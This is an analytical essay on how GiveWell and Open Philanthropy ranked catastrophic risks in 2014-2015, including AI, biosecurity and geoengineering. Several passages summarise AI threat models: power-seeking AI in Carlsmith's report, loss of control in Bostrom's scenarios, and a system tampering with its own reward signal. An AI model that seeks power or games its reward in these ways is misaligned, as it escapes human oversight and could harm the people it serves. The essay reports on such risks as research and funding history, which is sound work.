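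In the letter, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories wrote that AI research was progressing steadily and would probably affect society more and more. They considered the potential benefits huge, so they thought it important to study how to gain them while avoiding "potential pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They thought this research was timely and could begin at once.

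On 15 January Musk announced $10 million for research of this kind. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, he said he had signed the letter because "AI safety is important".

### What the letter was evidence of

Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". It saw the letter as evidence that many kinds of experts thought AI might carry real risks, and that useful research on those risks could and should begin. By March 2015, it considered the cause highly important and worthy of investment.

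The letter is much stronger evidence for the claim about research than for any claim about a catastrophe. It does not mention superintelligence or extinction. Those subjects appear only in an attached document on research priorities, where loss of control is one topic among many. That document quotes an earlier panel of AI researchers who reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", though they also wanted more research. A researcher could therefore sign the letter and still hold the majority view that Berger had described.

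Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, signed the open letter in 2015 and argued publicly the next year that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. The press often missed the distinction between supporting the letter and fearing superintelligence. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticised journalists who had treated the letter as a prediction of doom.

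GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) was uncertain what the letter's signatories had meant, but argued that the letter was a reason to act either way. If they were worried about losing control of advanced AI, the problem deserved more serious attention. If they had signed without thinking about that risk, the people best placed to examine it were failing to do so, which was also a reason for concern.

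The second half of this argument is weak. If the same researchers had refused to sign without explanation, GiveWell could equally have called that a failure to engage. If it would have drawn the same conclusion either way, it learned little from the signature. The argument does give some reason to doubt, as Karnofsky did, that experts had good grounds for their lack of concern, but it is not evidence of how large the danger is.

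The letter was better evidence of which opinions had become respectable. In its review of the year, the Future of Life Institute claimed that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and that "essentially everyone" there had signed the letter by the end. The institute had reason to exaggerate, but it didn't mention any new discovery about AI during those four days. Some guests may have heard the arguments properly for the first time, and others may have found it easier to agree in public once their colleagues had.

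Respectability still matters to a funder because researchers may avoid a field that could hurt their reputations, as young scientists had avoided solar geoengineering. Hinton and LeCun's endorsement reduced that risk, so the letter made the cause look more tractable. But the letter did not examine whether powerful agents were dangerous, so it was not the assessment that Berger had asked for.

### Later surveys of AI researchers

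In 2014, Berger had to judge the majority view from a set of slides and his own impressions. One survey from the time, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, asked about outcomes as well as timing. They invited the 100 most-cited authors in AI, and 29 replied. On average, respondents gave an 8 per cent chance that human-level machines would lead to an existential catastrophe. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that leading researchers did not think the danger negligible.

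Etzioni based his 2016 argument on a survey of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 25 per cent thought superintelligence would never arrive and 67.5 per cent thought it was more than 25 years away. But he asked when it would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous, and superintelligence may be worth preparing for even if it is 30 years away.

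Also in 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction. The survey also described Russell's argument that a highly capable machine with a badly specified goal could do great harm. About 70 per cent called this at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI.

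These answers separate the two opinions that Berger and Karnofsky had emphasised. Most researchers accepted that there was a problem, but most also thought it could wait. Berger had described a risk of 1 per cent or more as "reasonably high" for the most extreme harms. The median answer was above 1 per cent, although the survey set no time limit.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues received 2,778 replies to a larger survey. About 70 per cent of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 48 per cent in 2016. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was still 5 per cent. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Even so, about two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

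Only about a fifth of those invited replied in 2016, and a smaller share in 2023, so worried researchers may be over-represented. Grace had signed the 2015 letter as a MIRI researcher. People who build AI systems are also not necessarily good at forecasting their effects. Still, a donor who deferred to the majority, as Berger was inclined to do, would have had mixed guidance on funding safety research in 2016 but a reason to fund it by 2023.

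### The investigation of August 2015

GiveWell published its report on AI in August 2015, after Open Philanthropy had called the cause worthy of investment. The report was a shallow investigation, although the staff had been reading and talking about the subject for several years.

The report distinguished two main dangers. One was losing control of an advanced agent, as in Bostrom's scenarios. GiveWell called his argument "highly speculative" but plausible enough to prepare for. It compared humans' possible position to that of other species, whose welfare now often depends on human decisions. It also noted that human intelligence had developed fairly quickly in evolutionary terms, so a small advantage over other animals may have had enormous effects. GiveWell acknowledged that it had not documented the factual claims behind these comparisons.

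Steinhardt gave a more technical reason for concern. An AI system that learns a false fact may detect the error when its predictions fail, but it may never encounter evidence that it has learned the wrong values. Researchers might therefore make machines much more capable without becoming equally good at giving them suitable goals. He also pointed out that engineers can test a bridge against a few well-understood properties, but an AI agent might act in too many situations to be tested that way.

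The other danger was that people would use AI as a weapon or for social control. Governments could analyse surveillance data more efficiently, and hackers could take over devices connected to the internet. Dario Amodei, another scientific adviser, thought that automating military strategy might upset nuclear deterrence if one country expected another to do it first. He was then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. GiveWell thought misuse might be as important as loss of control, and noted that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had paid less attention to it. It mentioned unemployment and the moral standing of AI systems but did not examine either closely.

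GiveWell also listed several reasons why AI might never escape human control in the way Bostrom feared:

- Narrow systems, such as one that reads scientific papers and proposes experiments, might transform the world before anyone builds a general one.
- Developers might build advanced tools that answer questions before they build agents that choose actions. Karnofsky had made this argument in 2012.
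- A machine might satisfy a bad goal harmlessly, for example by tampering with its own reward signal.
- Progress beyond the human level might be slow. Chess programs took decades to go from matching strong amateurs to beating every human.

It concluded that the combination of extreme uncertainty, plausibility and very large stakes favoured preparing. Karnofsky had taken a similar position the previous year. The staff had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing, including in a discussion of *Superintelligence* on the website Edge, and found them "largely unconvincing". GiveWell agreed with Russell that many critics had attacked weaker arguments, such as the idea that machines would become conscious and turn evil.

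### How GiveWell treated timing

GiveWell relied for its forecasts on a survey by Müller and Bostrom, who defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Many of the researchers surveyed thought there was a substantial chance of such a system within 10 to 40 years, and many gave it a 10 per cent chance within 10 years. GiveWell had not checked these judgements and did not know how much weight to put on the details. It did not report the survey's findings on the chance of a catastrophe.

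GiveWell guessed that the largest risks were at least a couple of decades away. Work done in 2015 might therefore be wasted, because others would do the most important research once the dangers were closer and easier to understand. But GiveWell argued that AI might arrive sooner, and that a mature research field might be needed years beforehand and would take a long time to build. Some of the work would also help with nearer problems, such as autonomous weapons and surveillance.

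These replies make early work reasonable but do not show that it would succeed. GiveWell said it was "intuitively plausible" that progress on the proposed research would reduce the risk, and cited Amodei and Steinhardt's agreement. The research included teaching machines to learn human values, making their decisions easier to understand, and making them recognise when they might be wrong. Both advisers were machine learning researchers, so they could judge whether the projects made technical sense, but they also belonged to the field that would receive the money.

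### Who was already working on it

Besides Musk's $10 million, GiveWell found five organisations interested in the risks, all small or new: MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, the centre at Cambridge and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Very few of the people working on the problem were experts in machine learning.

GiveWell thought it was too early to campaign for regulation, because people understood neither the risks nor the policy options well. It expected research funding to make unnecessary rules less likely, since governments might feel less need to act if scientists were already paying attention to the risks.

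The report's open questions covered most of what a funder would want to know:

- how soon advanced AI might arrive, and what risks it would bring
- which technical research mattered most, and who should do it
- what policy work could reduce the danger of misuse
- whether to build the field by paying for doctorates and fellowships
- whether methods from other fields, such as nuclear weapons policy, would carry over
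- whether misuse or loss of control was the larger risk

### The first grant

Musk's gift left Open Philanthropy unsure whether AI still needed its money. About 300 teams responded to the Future of Life Institute's request for research proposals. They applied for a total of nearly $100 million, but the institute planned to award only $6 million in the first round. Lempel and Amodei reviewed the applications and found that $6 million would not cover all the promising ones. Around May, Open Philanthropy told the institute that it expected to recommend at least $1 million.

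The final amount was $1,186,000, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Together with Musk's money, it paid for 37 projects. Three aimed to help AI systems learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Others dealt with machines that explain their decisions, human control of weapons, and the economic effects of AI.

The grant also solved an accounting problem. Musk's money had to be spent at $2 million a year for three years, so each one-year project used part of the first year's money and left an equal amount unspent in each later year. Lempel restructured several projects to run longer, and the new grant helped pay for shorter ones.

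GiveWell was impressed by the applications but found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than the institute's estimate had implied. The institute advised finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams withdrew. This may help explain why few of the funded projects concerned deep learning, one of the most active areas of AI research at the time.

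Many of the people involved already knew one another. Daniel Dewey, who helped the institute run the competition, was a friend and former colleague of Beckstead, who took part in the grant decision. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. MIRI submitted two proposals. At the time, its former director worked for GiveWell, and its current director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. GiveWell disclosed all of this, and an expert panel judged the proposals. But the field was so small that Open Philanthropy could hardly find well-informed advice from people with no stake in it.

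The demand from applicants was also weaker evidence than it looked, because academics apply for money when it is available, and some may describe their existing work in whatever terms a funder wants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says the staff had become more concerned about this.

The 2017 review estimated that about 8 of the 37 projects would not have been funded without the grant, although the institute might have funded some of them by cutting others. Six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Together, the 37 projects had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and their researchers had organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought the competition had made safety research seem more legitimate, but that its own money had probably added little to this effect, since the competition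 would have gone ahead anyway. Lempel believed the results were worth the money but was less sure they were worth the time he had spent.

### From a grant to a full-time role

In a September 2015 update, GiveWell wrote that it could have made the same grant with less work and made more progress on hiring a biosecurity specialist. The grant was well below the $5 million that Open Philanthropy had set for a "big bet".

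Open Philanthropy still raised the priority of AI. In March it had thought there was too little work in the field to occupy a full-time specialist. By September the number of projects and interest in the field were growing quickly, and it thought a specialist might be necessary. It hired Dewey as a contractor to investigate what a funder could do, on the understanding that he might later take a permanent job.

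Karnofsky, too, had changed his mind "fairly dramatically" over several years about the importance of AI risk and about the ideas and people of the effective altruism community, which included many of those most worried about AI. He explained these changes in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. Dewey would work on it full-time, and Beckstead and Karnofsky would give it significant time.

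## How the risks were ranked against each other

AI rose from a tentative third place to a major priority in a little over a year and a half. Open Philanthropy published three main rankings of the catastrophic risks in that time. Biosecurity ranked first in June 2014 and March 2015, and tied with AI for first in September 2015.

Open Philanthropy ranked the risks without using a formula. In June 2014 Berger gave the order in which he would choose them if he had to decide that day, and warned that he had low confidence in it. For the two later rankings, Open Philanthropy published a spreadsheet in which it rated each risk in words such as "high" or "medium-low" and gave most causes a priority from 1 to 5.

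| Cause | June 2014 | March 2015 | September 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1st: credible threat now, perhaps a larger one later, few foundations | 1: high risk, fairly strong opportunities, great need for a specialist | Search for a full-time hire |
| AI | 3rd: possible extreme harm, but most experts unconcerned | 2: high risk, but unclear what Musk's gift had left to fund | Trial of a full-time hire: credible opportunities in a growing field |
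| Solar geoengineering | 2nd: possible fast response to extreme warming, danger of conflict, little funding | 2: possibly very strong opportunities, but few people to fund | 2 |
| Geomagnetic storms | Not a leading contender: conflicting evidence | 2: fairly strong opportunities, pending Roodman's report | 2 |
| Work on several risks at once | Not listed | 2: some specific grants to assess | 2 |
| Nuclear war | Not a leading contender: more crowded | 3: few suitable opportunities left | 3 |
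| Food security | Not listed | 3: no agreement on promising projects | 3 |
| Climate change, except geoengineering | Not a leading contender: more crowded | 4: most options already well funded | 4 |
| Volcanoes | Not a leading contender: no way to prevent eruptions | 4: low risk, few ideas | 4 |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Investigation still to come | 4: no strong ideas for reducing the risk | 4 |
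| Asteroids | Not a leading contender: tiny remaining risk | 5: low risk, largest asteroids already tracked | 5 |
| Antibiotic resistance | Not a leading contender: no threat to civilisation | 5: low risk | 5 |
| Disaster shelters | Study under way | 5: little to gain from more shelters | 5 |

Environmental damage from engineered microorganisms had no priority in March, because the investigation was unfinished, and priority 3 in September.

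The September column understates the gap between the top two causes and the rest. Its numbers show priorities for Open Philanthropy's generalist staff, and Open Philanthropy thought all of the remaining causes were unlikely to be a priority in the near term.

AI rose unevenly in the ranking. In October 2014 Karnofsky named biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders and put AI among several causes that the staff were still investigating. The conference in Puerto Rico then persuaded Open Philanthropy that AI was important. AI moved up between March and September 2015 because Open Philanthropy saw more for a funder to do. Its rating of the danger from AI stayed at "high", but its rating of the need for a specialist rose from "low" to "medium", and it now thought credible opportunities existed, though they were hard to evaluate.

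### How Berger compared unlike risks

Berger gave three reasons why biosecurity, geoengineering and AI stood out:

- They had more potential than the other risks, except nuclear weapons, to do direct harm so extreme that it would probably change the long-term course of civilisation.
- The chance of such harm in the next 50 to 100 years was very hard to quantify but "potentially reasonably high (1%+)".
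- Philanthropists paid them very little attention.

A disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening over a century has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. If it killed 300 million people, it would cause 30,000 expected deaths a year, about 330 times Harris's estimate for asteroids. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so a risk that only just passed the test would be as high a priority as ordinary global health work only if its death toll were much larger or future generations were given some weight.

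Berger did not calculate the 1 per cent figure. He gave no separate estimate for any of the three risks, and Open Philanthropy had acknowledged in the overview of February 2014 that it had no credible estimates of how likely such risks were. The period was also imprecise, and a 1 per cent chance in 50 years is about 2 per cent in 100. His wording let a risk pass if its probability might be 1 per cent, even if nobody had shown that it was.

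This test favours risks that nobody can measure. Asteroids failed it because astronomers had good enough data to put the remaining risk at about 1 in 100,000, while AI passed because nobody had data that could put its risk below 1 per cent. Berger had a reason to treat them differently, because humanity's long survival limits how large natural risks can be but not how large the risks from new or future technologies can be. However, this only shows that the danger from AI could be large.

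The 1 per cent threshold also separated the risks less than the list suggests. Berger thought a volcanic eruption large enough to cause major crop failures might happen as often as once in 10,000 years, or just under 1 per cent a century. Kappenman's estimates for solar storms were far above 1 per cent. Volcanoes ranked lower mainly because nobody knew how to prevent an eruption, and solar storms because the evidence that they could cause a lasting worldwide disaster was weak.

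In the March 2015 spreadsheet, Open Philanthropy gave numbers for only a few scenarios, such as a more than 50 per cent chance of a major natural pandemic within a century. It described the likelihood of the worst scenarios in words, calling an engineered pandemic "highly uncertain but quite plausible", a hostile AI agent "highly uncertain but plausible", and a nuclear winter "highly uncertain but somewhat plausible". These phrases rank the scenarios without showing how much more likely one is than another.

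Open Philanthropy described a war over geoengineering or climate change as "somewhat conjunctive". When a reader of its update asked what this meant, Karnofsky replied that the scenario required more than one fairly specific event. To use invented numbers, if there were a 10 per cent chance that a country would cool the planet without the consent of others, and a 10 per cent chance that doing so would lead to a disastrous war, the chance of both would be 1 per cent, which is Berger's threshold. Karnofsky added that for the most uncertain risks, the staff had little more to judge by than the number of events required.

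### From commitments to "big bets"

In early 2014, GiveWell planned to commit to one to three catastrophic risks by the end of the year. Karnofsky (2015) wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project* that the staff had not met the goal "as initially envisioned", mainly because they had changed their minds about how to commit to a cause. They now kept a longer list and looked for a high-priority cause with an unusually good grant or job candidate.

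GiveWell's *Expert philanthropy vs. broad philanthropy* (2014) explains the reasoning. Most large foundations hire specialists who each work on one cause. A specialist can learn the field once and then judge many grants in it, but a foundation with few managers can cover only a few causes this way. The alternative was to follow many causes in less depth and fund only the best opportunities.

The argument for breadth began from the fact that grantees will always know more about their work than a funder does. If 10 per cent of grants produce 90 per cent of the results, a funder may do better by searching widely for outstanding grantees than by making finer distinctions within one field. Specialists may also interfere too much. GiveWell's examples of successful broad funders were Ed Scott, a donor who had helped build at least four organisations and then let them run themselves, and the Sandler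 Foundation, which had helped found several prominent groups without keeping permanent specialists. GiveWell admitted that it knew little about either. Two successful donors are also weak evidence, because broad funders who chose badly get little attention.

GiveWell also thought it might be inefficient to have a full-time specialist in a field with few people to fund. This concern mattered most for the catastrophic risks, because several of the most neglected fields were also the smallest.

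In March 2015, Open Philanthropy defined a "big bet" as a full-time hire or a grant of at least $5 million, and aimed to be in the late stages of making at least one within six months. It thought it had a moderate chance of succeeding, and planned to narrow its list if it failed. Keeping the choice open was also useful because, according to Open Philanthropy's *Key questions about philanthropy part 2*, changing focus areas can have serious downsides, since commitment is important in a funder.

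When ranking the risks, Open Philanthropy now also considered whether it could find a specialist and make use of one. It explained this most fully in an update on US policy, where it ran a similar process. In criminal justice, it wanted to hire someone because it saw many organisations to support and many state and local governments to influence. In land use reform, it could not think of enough valuable work to fill a full-time job, and it expected a suitable person to be hard to find because the field was small.

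Biosecurity resembled criminal justice, while geoengineering and AI resembled land use reform. In March, Open Philanthropy rated the danger from AI as high as the danger from biological threats, but rated the need for a specialist "low" for AI and "very high" for biosecurity. Its explanation for ranking biosecurity first listed suitability for a full-time hire before importance, tractability and crowdedness.

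Open Philanthropy rated the need for a specialist "high" for nuclear weapons and climate change, but ranked them only third and fourth because it saw few good opportunities left. The rating mainly helped it choose among causes it already found attractive.

The 2015 lists were partly plans for how staff would spend their time. This was a problem for very neglected fields such as geoengineering, which had too few researchers to keep a specialist busy. If a funder waits for such a field to grow before supporting it, the field may stay small.

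AI avoided this problem because other donors expanded the field, and by September GiveWell saw that growth as a reason to consider a full-time hire. In a very small field, money from other donors can create the people and projects a later funder needs, though it can also make the cause more crowded.

The first six months did not go as planned. By September 2015, Open Philanthropy had found two specialists for its work on US policy but none for catastrophic risks. Its largest effort on those risks had produced the $1.2 million AI grant. The funder still uses the ranking rule, however. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic cause selection* says it will hold off on entering some areas if it cannot find the right person to lead the work.

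### The ranking without one of the criteria

The table below gives the chances, the worst harms and the approximate yearly spending for five of the risks. The quoted phrases come from the March 2015 spreadsheet, and most of the figures come from the investigations.

| Risk | Chance within a century | Worst harm considered | Private money | Government money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1 in 100,000 for an untracked asteroid about 1 km wide | Impact by an asteroid more than 10 km wide | No yearly total; B612 hoped to raise $450 million for its telescope | About $20 million from NASA |
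| Nuclear war | No figure; nuclear winter "somewhat plausible" | Nuclear winter after a war between major powers | $31 million | $12.6 billion requested in the US for 2016, mostly for the stockpile |
| Solar geoengineering | No figure; "somewhat conjunctive, but plausible" | War or other major instability | Very little | Most of $11 million worldwide |
| Biosecurity | Over 50 per cent for a major natural pandemic; an engineered one "quite plausible" | Pandemic designed to kill as many people as possible | $1.5 million from Skoll | $5.6 billion in the US |
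| AI | No figure; "plausible" | Extremely powerful agent with the wrong values | About $2 million in 2014, then Musk's $10 million gift | None identified |

With all three criteria, Berger's order in 2014 was biosecurity, geoengineering and AI, with nuclear war and asteroids left out.

If crowdedness is ignored, nuclear war ranks among the top risks. Berger thought it was the only other risk that could match his top three for extreme harm, but he left it out because other philanthropists already funded work on it. Donors had also helped to reduce nuclear dangers before, through the research behind the Nunn-Lugar programme, while nobody had comparable evidence that philanthropy could reduce the risks from geoengineering or AI. A reasonable order on this basis would be biosecurity, nuclear war, AI, geoengineering and asteroids, although the middle three are close.

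The climate change ratings show more clearly how much crowdedness mattered. In September 2015, Open Philanthropy gave geoengineering and the rest of climate change the same ratings for danger, with the same explanations, but made geoengineering priority 2 and the rest priority 4. It ranked the rest lower because clean energy, carbon pricing and adaptation already had plenty of money.

If importance is left out of the ranking, geoengineering comes first, because Open Philanthropy thought its opportunities might be "very strong". Biosecurity is second and asteroids, with "moderate" opportunities, third. AI's opportunities were too uncertain to rank with confidence, and few remained for work on nuclear war. Antibiotic resistance, which is last on the full list, would tie with biosecurity, because Open Philanthropy rated the opportunities in both "relatively strong".

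If tractability is left out of the ranking, biosecurity and AI tie for first, followed by geoengineering, nuclear war and asteroids. AI rises the most compared with Berger's list. This is close to Karnofsky's view in 2014, when he accepted a low chance of success because the stakes were so high.

Biosecurity ranks first or second in every version, so its place is more secure than that of the other two contenders. However, the same staff made all the ratings, often from the same few conversations.

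According to its policy update, Open Philanthropy looked for causes that stood out on one of the three criteria and were competitive on the other two. Antibiotic resistance failed this test because the danger was too small, however good the opportunities were. The rule also helps explain why geomagnetic storms, with a "medium-low" risk and fairly strong opportunities, ranked above nuclear war, with a "medium-high" risk and few opportunities.

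The ranking also depends on how severe a disaster must be to count. For the September spreadsheet, Open Philanthropy used two levels that Beckstead had defined the month before. A Level 1 event kills hundreds of millions of people, and a Level 2 event causes human extinction. Biosecurity and AI were the only causes with a "high" rating at both levels. Nuclear war was "high" at Level 1 but only "medium" at Level 2, because the staff found it hard to see how even an extreme war could directly kill everyone.

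Donors who disagreed about whether only extinction matters could still agree to fund work on biosecurity and AI. The case for funding work on the risk of nuclear war was weaker for donors concerned only with extinction.

How the staff divided risks into causes also affected the rankings. Geoengineering looked neglected because they had separated it from climate change, but they did not separate nuclear winter from nuclear policy. Carl Shulman suggested in a comment on Beckstead's post that institutions might neglect the parts of a risk that could cause extinction, and gave the thin scientific literature on nuclear winter as an example. Beckstead replied that the most extreme events were generally about as neglected as less extreme ones, but agreed that people discussed nuclear winter much less than other parts of nuclear policy. If the staff had treated nuclear winter as a separate cause,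 it might have looked as promising as geoengineering.

### Why government money counted differently

Berger called asteroids more crowded than other risks because NASA and the B612 Foundation were already paying attention to them. He said biosecurity was not very crowded, at least among philanthropists. The US government, however, spent about 280 times as much on biosecurity as NASA spent on finding asteroids.

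Berger said the distinction between government and philanthropic money was "at least potentially meaningful". The two kinds of funder have different incentives and constraints, and a philanthropist might influence much larger sums of government spending. A large public budget could therefore make a small donation more valuable, if few other donors were trying to influence that budget.

This is partly right, since governments often cannot pay for advocacy. The size of the budget also matters. One per cent of even the dedicated biosecurity budget was $4.8 million a year, while 1 per cent of NASA's spending on asteroids was $200,000.

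But the same reasoning gives a donor more reason to work on asteroids than the label "crowded" suggests. NASA lacked the money to meet its target, so a donor could have campaigned for a larger budget. If only philanthropic money counts, the field was hardly crowded, because the main private group was still trying to raise money for its first telescope.

Nuclear security is a harder case for Berger's argument. Governments spent billions of dollars on it, and the Nunn-Lugar Act was better evidence of philanthropic influence than anything in biosecurity. The difference was that private donors were already spending more on nuclear security for each government dollar they might influence. Foundations spent about 25 cents on nuclear security for every $100 in the budget of the main US nuclear agency. In biosecurity, Skoll spent about 3 cents for every $100 of federal money. This comparison is rough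 because the government budgets cover different kinds of work and the figures come from different years. Counting only government money for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and for programmes devoted entirely to biosecurity, the figures are about $1.60 and 30 cents.

Berger's distinction therefore supports ranking biosecurity above nuclear war, but it does not explain why NASA's money counted against asteroids. The better reason to leave asteroids out was that NASA had already removed most of the risk. Whoever the current funders are, the useful question is what remains to be done and whether they will do it. By that standard, NASA's work was a strong reason to look elsewhere, but the billions of dollars for general preparedness gave little indication of who was working on engineered pandemics.

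### AI compared with the other risks

By early 2016, Karnofsky thought AI stood out "unusually strongly" on all three criteria, partly because it was a possible extinction risk that received very little funding. Biosecurity was also a possible extinction risk, but it had a large government budget. Established foundations already worked on nuclear war. Geoengineering received little funding, but there was a weaker case for considering it an extinction risk.

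AI also had practical advantages. A respected group of researchers had just endorsed work on AI safety, hundreds of teams had applied for grants, and a possible specialist was already working for Open Philanthropy on a trial basis. Beckstead and Karnofsky knew the subject and were willing to spend significant time on it. These advantages made AI easier to choose under a rule that favored risks with good opportunities to hire, though they didn't make AI more dangerous.

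The risk from AI lacked the historical evidence that supported the other risks. Asteroids had left craters, pandemics had killed tens of millions of people, and two cities had suffered nuclear attacks, but no AI system had caused a disaster on a comparable scale. Researchers had also never measurably reduced the risk from AI, whereas astronomers had found most of the large asteroids and governments had dismantled thousands of warheads.

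Open Philanthropy's view of AI's tractability changed quickly. In September 2015, it rated the opportunities in AI "highly uncertain". A few months later, Karnofsky counted tractability among the cause's unusual strengths, citing investigations since then, and promised to explain why in later posts. He was still unsure whether Open Philanthropy would give much money to the field in 2016. The main aim was to prepare for later grants, and he accepted that the time he and Beckstead spent on AI would leave less for choosing other causes.

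## Criticisms of the method and later estimates of the same risks

Open Philanthropy chose its two main catastrophic risks mostly by interviewing experts and comparing the staff's impressions. Critics have objected to how it gathered evidence, whom it listened to and how it compared causes, and its own staff raised some of these objections first. Forecasters later made numerical estimates of most of the same risks, so readers can check some of the rankings.

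### Thin and partly unpublished evidence

The June 2014 ranking relied mainly on shallow investigations, which Berger himself called "far from comprehensive". The staff had picked causes that already looked promising, often because few other philanthropists seemed interested or because someone in their network had suggested an idea. They could easily have missed a cause that nobody in that network had thought of.

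Outsiders could not check all of the evidence. Many of the conversations with people who compared the risks were informal, and Berger could point to public notes from only two, with Carl Shulman and Seth Baum.

The best reply is that Open Philanthropy used a shallow investigation only to choose what to study next, so it did not have to prove anything. If the staff were too optimistic about a cause, they would probably find out at the next stage. This defends the early work on biosecurity and geoengineering well, because the staff followed it with many more conversations.

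This defence is weaker for their decisions to reject causes. Most rejected causes never reached a next stage, so a mistaken rejection could go unnoticed. Solar storms were an exception, and Roodman needed months to re-estimate that risk. The defence applies least well to AI, because GiveWell's only report on it was shallow and came out after Open Philanthropy had called the cause worthy of investment.

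### Advisers from one movement

Berger also disclosed that most of the people who compared catastrophic risks seemed to have connections to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. GiveWell had strong ties to the movement too. People who read the same books and share the same moral assumptions may make the same mistakes, so agreement about AI among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who formed their opinions independently.

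Open Philanthropy could reply that most of the specialists it consulted on nuclear weapons, pandemics and the climate came from outside the movement. The problem mainly affects the case for prioritizing AI risk and the comparisons between risks.

Other organisations have since compared similar sets of risks. In a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, the research organisation RAND (2024) assessed AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing over the next decade, but it did not expect the risk from supervolcanoes or from asteroid and comet impacts to grow. This matches Berger's view that people now create most of the danger. PreventionWeb's *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse?* summarises a study of solar storms, supervolcanoes, pandemics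 and AI, which found that AI probably posed the highest risk and was the hardest to predict.

This agreement supports the list of risks, but RAND's assessment came ten years after Berger's ranking. By then effective altruists had spent years drawing attention to AI, so later researchers may not have reached their views independently.

### How the three criteria overlap

Robert Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, described how one fact can affect the seemingly separate tests of importance, crowdedness and tractability, and so provide most of the case for a cause. A cause that nobody works on scores well for neglect. It may then also score well for importance, because the problem remains serious, and for tractability, because nobody has tried the most promising approaches.

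Open Philanthropy's rankings show signs that the attention a risk already received also affected how much opportunity the staff saw in it. Berger took the neglect of catastrophic risks as a hint that easy work remained. In nuclear war, by contrast, other foundations' spending made the field crowded in 2014 and also helps explain why the staff saw few suitable opportunities left in 2015.

As the reference site EA Concepts points out, the criteria also cannot rank two causes when each does better on a different criterion. For example, nuclear war could do more harm than solar geoengineering but had more funders, so the staff had to decide how much each difference mattered.

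One solution is to define the criteria so that they multiply together. The essay *Against neglectedness* sets out a version used by the careers charity 80,000 Hours:

- Scale is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Solvability is the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the per cent increase in resources from each extra dollar.

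Multiplying the formula's factors gives the good done by an extra dollar, without counting any fact twice. But the formula strongly favours small fields. A 1 per cent increase in Skoll's $1.5 million for biosecurity would have cost $15,000, while the same increase in foundations' $31 million for nuclear security would have cost $310,000. If both increases did the same amount of good, a dollar would have done about 20 times as much good in biosecurity.

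*Against neglectedness* argues that this approach gives neglect too much weight. In practice, increasing funding for a small field may do a very different amount of good from increasing it for a crowded one. A small field may have nobody ready to use the money, as Open Philanthropy found with geoengineering. An experienced organisation in a crowded field may have an excellent project that other donors have turned down, and funding it could be the best grant available in any field.

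Wiblin still favoured using the framework, with care. EA Concepts also reports Michael Dickens's complaint that people sometimes use the framework to choose between interventions, when it is suited only to choosing a focus area. Open Philanthropy largely avoided that mistake by using the criteria to choose causes, looking for specific opportunities within them, and judging each grant separately. But it searched less thoroughly in causes it had already ranked low, so it was more likely to miss an excellent project in a crowded field.

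### The missing quantitative models

In *Should Open Philanthropy build detailed quantitative models which estimate global catastrophic risk?* (April 2024), Vasco Grilo pointed out that Open Philanthropy had spent $828 million, in 2022 dollars, on catastrophic risks without publishing a detailed model of their size. He wanted models that would give the probability of losing a given share of the world's population or economic output in a year. He thought this would help with choosing between causes and with reducing each risk.

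Ryan Greenblatt replied that Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* might count. Carlsmith broke the danger into steps and multiplied their probabilities. Hadshar, who wrote about AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the first four:

1. Developers will be able to build AI systems of the relevant kind by 2070, at an affordable cost (65 per cent).
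2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent).
3. Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than attractive ones that do (40 per cent).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great harm, such as over $1 trillion of damage (65 per cent).

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135, or about 14 per cent

Grilo objected that Carlsmith had guessed each probability directly, whereas a detailed model would calculate it from other quantities. The result is very sensitive to these guesses. If each of the four probabilities were a third lower, the result would fall from 14 per cent to less than 3 per cent.

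Saul Munn suggested that Open Philanthropy might have models it did not publish. Grilo assumed it did, but thought they were probably simple. He accepted that a detailed model of biological attacks might give attackers useful information. But he quoted Open Philanthropy's own description of a safer approach, which leaves out most of the biology and starts from how often comparable attacks and accidents have happened.

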